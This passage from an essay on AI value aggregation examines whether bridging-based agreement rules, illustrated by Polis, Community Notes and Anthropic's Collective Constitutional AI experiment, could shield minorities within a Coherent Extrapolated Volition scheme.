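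A mistaken limit also does more harm if people can't repeal it. Kazeev and Phan want developers to publish each version of the floor with their reasons, and to let affected communities, researchers and regulators challenge it. Developers can correct a bad rule in an ordinary AI system when they release the next version. Yudkowsky was planning for an AI that might settle the future permanently, so people might never be able to correct a mistake in its starting rules.

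Programmers could require very strong agreement to repeal a limit, but this would not bind three hundred warriors who all agreed, because they would meet any threshold. The rule would bind them only if it required consent from people outside their group.

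## Requiring agreement between groups that usually disagree

Three hundred warriors can meet any threshold because the agreement test counts only how many of them agree and how strongly. A different test could give credit only for agreement between people who usually disagree. If Belfast's Catholics and Protestants both wanted a new hospital, their agreement would count for a lot, while a hundred thousand Catholics agreeing about what to do with Protestants would count for little.

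Two systems already apply rules like this: Polis, a website for public consultations, and Community Notes, which adds corrections to misleading posts on X (formerly Twitter). Both use people's present opinions without extrapolating them, so they can show how such a rule behaves but not what wiser people would agree on.

### How Polis multiplies agreement

People who take part in a Polis consultation write short statements and vote on one another's, choosing "agree", "disagree" or "pass". Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021), in *Polis*, describe what the software does with the votes:

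1. It puts them in a table with a row for each person and a column for each statement, scoring 1 for agree, −1 for disagree and 0 for pass. It fills gaps with the statement's average and drops anyone who voted on fewer than seven statements.
2. It subtracts each statement's average from its column, then finds the two directions along which people differ most. These form a map on which people who vote alike are close together.
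3. It divides the map into between two and five clusters, using whichever number separates people best.
4. For each cluster, it estimates the chance that a member agrees with a given statement as (1 + agree votes) / (2 + all votes).
5. It multiplies the clusters' estimates together.

Small and colleagues call the result "group-aware consensus". Other researchers call it group-informed consensus.

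Suppose there are two clusters. If 90% of one and 20% of the other agree with a statement, it scores 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18. A second statement that 60% of each cluster agrees with scores 0.36, twice as much, although the averages of the two clusters' agreement rates are close, at 55% and 60%. When the clusters differ in size, the product can rank the statements in the opposite order from overall support. If the first cluster contains nine tenths of the participants, 83% of all participants support the first statement and only 60% support the second. The toy rule, with opposition counted double and everyone fully for or against, would score them 0.49 and −0.20. The product stays at 0.18 and 0.36 because it ignores cluster size.

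Requiring agreement between groups can protect a small group from a large one. In a city that was 95% Catholic, a proposal to expel the Protestants would score 0.85 under the toy rule if every Catholic wanted it. If the Protestants formed their own cluster and all opposed it, the product would be close to zero.

Polis had its first large test in national policy in 2015, when Taiwan was deciding how to regulate Uber. Nearly 2,000 people took part, including taxi drivers, Uber drivers and passengers. After moderators removed unclear and repeated statements, and the software dropped people who had cast too few votes, 1,238 participants and 98 statements remained. Participants split into one group that favoured Uber and one that opposed it, but both wanted drivers to have liability insurance and thought safety came first. Agreement also depended on wording. Uber's opponents tended to reject the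 claim that taxi drivers "have bad manners", but they did not dispute that taxi services could improve.

### How Community Notes scores a note

On X, volunteers write notes about posts they consider misleading, and other volunteers rate the notes as helpful or not. Twitter began testing the system in January 2021 under the name Birdwatch. At first it accepted any note that at least 84% of raters called helpful, a rule that an organised group could exploit. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, describe the replacement that they developed at Twitter. It predicts the rating that each user u will give each note n, where 1 means helpful and 0 means unhelpful:

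predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + (f_u × f_n)

- μ is the general tendency of raters to call notes helpful.
- i_u is this rater's leniency.
- i_n is the note's own term, meaning the appeal that nothing else in the formula explains.
- f_u and f_n are the viewpoints of the rater and the note. Their product is positive if the two lean the same way and negative if they lean in opposite ways.

The system infers the viewpoints from the ratings alone. It uses matrix factorisation, which finds the values that best reproduce all the ratings, and it penalises large values. The penalty on the first three terms is five times as heavy as the penalty on the viewpoints (0.15 against 0.03), so the system explains the ratings by viewpoint as far as it can before raising the note's own term. In the 2022 version, X's users saw a note only if its own term reached 0.40. The system labelled a note unhelpful at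 −0.08 or below, and notes in between needed more ratings.

A simplified case shows how much the uneven penalty matters. Suppose every rater has a viewpoint of either +1 or −1, nobody is unusually lenient, and μ is 0.4. Ten raters at +1 call a note helpful, and nobody at −1 rates it. This leaves 0.6 to be explained by viewpoint and the note's own term. Because viewpoint has the smaller penalty, it accounts for about five sixths of that amount, and the note's own term is about 0.1. A thousand more helpful ratings from the same side would not raise the term above 0.1, much as a uniform base's effective size stops growing however many members it has. But if two raters at −1 also called the note helpful, its own term would pass 0.40, because viewpoint could no longer explain why both sides liked it.

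X has since added steps, but according to its March 2025 documentation, matrix factorisation still determined every note's final status. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026) used X's published code to calculate the same note term from ratings up to May 2026.

After scoring all the notes once, the 2022 system also removed raters whose early ratings matched these provisional results less than 66% of the time, and raters who had written too many poor notes. These filters removed about half of the raters. They keep out careless and malicious people, but could also exclude someone who sincerely disagrees with both sides. An AI that dropped people whose wishes rarely matched the consensus would similarly shrink the group whose volition it extrapolates.

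### What the rule publishes and what it holds back

Wojcik and colleagues compared the new rule with the 84% rule in a survey of 7,387 Twitter users in December 2021. Some respondents saw a misleading tweet alone, and others saw it with a note. Notes chosen by the 84% rule made people 22% less likely to agree with the tweet, while notes chosen by matrix factorisation made them 41% less likely. Respondents also found the matrix factorisation notes more helpful, by about three percentage points among Democrats and ten among Republicans. The researchers used this survey to choose among several methods, so luck may have inflated the result for the method they chose. When they surveyed 15,935 people the following April, its notes made people 26% less likely to agree with the tweet.

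The survey still suggests that agreement across a political divide can be a better filter than a very large majority. The published notes also seem to be fairly accurate. X's *Introduction* to the programme claims that professional reviewers in its pilot rarely agreed that a note was inaccurate. *Community Notes* (2025), a study of the programme in different languages, cites outside research that found helpful notes tend to be accurate on at least some subjects. But both sides can check a note's factual claim against the same sources, and there may be nothing comparable to check when people disagree about what to do with the Moon.

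The rule also holds back many accurate notes. According to a 2024 report by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, which the same study cites, 74% of accurate notes about election misinformation never got enough agreement to appear. *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (2025) found that the share of notes rated helpful had been broadly falling since May 2024, and that ordinary users never see most notes. *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* (2025) found that notes that were rated helpful took an average of 21.7 hours to get that rating after they were written, with a median of 6.2 hours. A published note can also lose its status as more ratings come in, as *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) explains.

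A shortage of ratings, as well as disagreement, can cause these failures. *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025), which covers the programme's first four years, found that contributors concentrate on a small share of the content, so many notes may never get enough ratings from people who usually disagree. An AI that modelled everyone's extrapolated wishes would not have this shortage, so it would probably stay silent less often than Community Notes does, though it would face harder questions.

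Organised groups have tried to vote down notes they dislike. Columbia Journalism Review's *As Tech Companies Further Embrace Community Notes, Tow Center Speaks to Contributors* describes a note that earned a helpful rating about three hours after it was proposed. The author of the corrected post then asked more than 160,000 Telegram subscribers to rate the note as unhelpful, and it lost its status after about a day. This doesn't prove that the subscribers caused the change, but the Tow Center, a journalism research group, found at least twenty other appeals by this channel and another. Nobody could recruit extrapolated volitions this way, because they aren't votes that people can cast strategically. The organisers of a base could still cheat earlier, by choosing members who quarrel over small matters but agree about the goal the organisers care about.

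### Choosing rules for a language model

In 2023 the AI company Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, used Polis to choose rules for a language model. Anthropic trains its Claude models partly with a "constitution", a list of principles that a model compares possible answers against. For *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), Huang, Liao and colleagues asked the American public to write an alternative list.

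They recruited 1,002 adults who matched the US population in age, gender, income and region. The participants cast 38,252 votes and submitted 1,127 statements about how an AI should behave, of which 275 remained after moderation. Polis divided the participants into two groups. Most statements had broad support in both, with a median group-aware consensus of 0.70, but scores ranged from 0.04 to 0.96, so the researchers needed a cutoff.

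Huang and colleagues had no natural cutoff for the agreement score. Anthropic's own constitution contained 95 distinct ideas, so they worked down the public's statements from the highest score until they also had 95, which put the cutoff at 0.723. A statement with equal support in both groups needed about 85% in each, and no statement could pass with less than 72.3% in either. This is a demanding standard, but it depended on the length of Anthropic's constitution. If that list had been twice as long, the cutoff would have been lower. Huang and colleagues were open about this. They wanted two lists of similar size so that they could compare the resulting models fairly.

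About half of the concepts in the two constitutions overlapped. The public's version put more emphasis on objectivity and making answers accessible to people with disabilities. The researchers then trained two models that differed only in their constitution. The model trained on the public's version showed less social bias in all nine categories tested, and the two models performed about equally well in language and mathematics.

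These results don't show that the model followed the public's rules. Huang and colleagues had no direct way to measure that, and *C3AI* (2025), a later paper on writing constitutions, noted that nobody had yet investigated how closely such a model follows any particular principle. The process also left the model to resolve conflicts between principles, although people who agree on the principles often disagree about how to resolve those conflicts.

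*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) welcomes the more democratic approach but objects that it is a kind of majority rule, because the principles that most participants choose govern everyone. This is partly unfair, since a principle that only the larger group liked would have failed. But it describes well what happens to a minority that Polis does not place in its own group. Suppose 10% of participants strongly object to a principle that everyone else supports. If they are spread evenly across the two clusters, the principle scores 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and passes. If the same people formed a third cluster, the principle would score close to zero.

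People outside the sample had no chance to object. The researchers excluded anyone unfamiliar with generative AI because participants in a trial run had struggled with the task. Their recruitment company also could not balance the sample by race. The researchers consulted nobody outside the United States and warned that other populations might choose different principles.

### Camps that nobody consulted

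CEV could use the same product, with extrapolated wishes in place of votes. If CEV extrapolated the wishes of everyone in Belfast, the rule would stop either side from expelling the other, however large its majority.

Requiring agreement between groups would do almost nothing in a uniform base. Polis doesn't test for a single group, so it always reports at least two. Suppose the three hundred warriors all want glorious deaths, but half want to die fighting with spears and half with swords. Polis might well report a spear camp and a sword camp. All 150 people in each camp would support glorious death, so each camp would have an estimated agreement rate of 151/152. The wish would score about 0.99, even though the deepest division among the warriors is only over which weapon to use.

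The cause is the second step of the Polis procedure, in which the software subtracts each statement's average. If everyone agrees with a statement, everyone's entry in that column becomes zero, and the statement has no effect on the map. Any value that the whole base shares, whether it is a quirk or the wish not to become paperclips, therefore disappears from the data before the software forms any clusters.

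Community Notes could also fail if its raters did not differ in viewpoint and the system set every viewpoint to zero. The last part of the formula would vanish, and a note's own term would reflect how many people liked it, after allowing for their leniency. The system would then just be counting supporters, and the warriors would win easily.

The programmers could partly repair this by naming the camps in advance. Polis estimates agreement in a camp that has cast no votes as (1 + 0) / (2 + 0), or one half. Suppose a Catholic-only base unanimously wants to expel the Protestants, but the rule requires Protestants to be counted as a camp. The proposal would score at most 0.5, below Anthropic's cutoff of 0.723. A second missing camp would lower the maximum to 0.25. Good proposals would fail too, so the Catholics couldn't pass anything until they consulted the people they had left out. But the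 programmers would need another source for the list of camps, because they couldn't tell who was missing from the votes of the people present.

The programmers would also have to decide whether the AI should group people before or after extrapolating their wishes. Years of simulated growing up together might end the quarrel between Catholics and Protestants, or the larger side might just wear down the smaller one. In either case, groups formed afterward would show little sign of the old division. The AI could instead use today's groups and check whether people's extrapolated wishes agree across them. Such agreement would be some evidence that a wish did not begin as one side's quirk. The evidence would be weaker if the two sides had spent those years persuading each other, since they would no longer be judging independently.

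### Which divisions should count

Even when everyone is in the base, the rule protects a group only if it measures the division between that group and others. The 2022 version of Community Notes placed every rater on a single line. Wojcik and colleagues tried a second dimension, but it reduced the error in predicting ratings only from 0.076 to 0.073. They left it out to keep the system simple, and expected to add dimensions as the number of contributors grew. A division improves these predictions only if it affects many ratings. If a persecuted group supplies 1% of the ratings, adding the division between it and everyone else may barely improve the predictions, even if the group has much to fear from the majority.

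The Oversight Board's *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes* explains why this matters outside the United States. Meta, the owner of Facebook, is building its own version of the programme. In 2025 it asked the board, which reviews its content decisions, where not to launch it. The board warned that placing people on a single line oversimplifies societies divided by politics, ethnicity, religion, language and caste at once. A misleading note about a minority could appear because the majority groups, who disagree about other things, all accept it. The board advised extreme caution where the system cannot easily represent the division that drives violence.

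A worldwide base would have the same problem. The widest gap among eight billion people might be between the religious and the secular, or between rich and poor countries. Belfast's Catholics and Protestants could then end up in the same cluster, where the Protestants' objections to their expulsion would hardly change the average. The Protestants would have to rely on the rest of the world to be indifferent to the plan or to support a general ban on expulsions.

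If the AI recognised more camps, fewer proposals would pass. When 90% of every camp supports a proposal, the product of their agreement rates is 0.81 with two camps, 0.59 with five and 0.12 with twenty. Using the lowest camp's agreement rate instead would keep the score at 0.9. But any new camp could still block any proposal by rejecting it, and if each person counted as a camp, the rule would require unanimity and produce the same deadlock.

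Being recognised as a camp would therefore be extremely valuable to a group. A minimum size would exclude small groups of fanatics, but also small peoples with good reason to fear their neighbours. To recognise the peoples but not the fanatics, the programmers would have to judge whose values deserve protection, which the agreement test was supposed to spare them.

Letting the data define the camps is not neutral, because the camps depend on which questions people answer. Huang and colleagues wrote 21 statements to start their consultation and decided which of the participants' statements to remove. They thought their own statements made little difference among 275, which is plausible. But Small and colleagues acknowledge that Polis relies on well-meaning moderators who do not suppress particular topics. If participants in a Belfast consultation could not vote on statements about religion,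 the software might group them by age or income, and a plan that both young and old Catholics liked might pass despite Protestants' objections.

If the programmers chose how to divide people into groups, they would gain the kind of influence Yudkowsky wanted to limit when he allowed them only about three tries at defining volition. They could ask extrapolated humanity to choose instead, but they would first need a rule for deciding when humanity had agreed on an answer. A majority could also choose divisions that hid the minority it wanted to overrule. Letting any group nominate itself would help only people already in the base. Belfast's Protestants would nominate themselves if they were included, but a Catholic-only base would contain nobody to nominate them.
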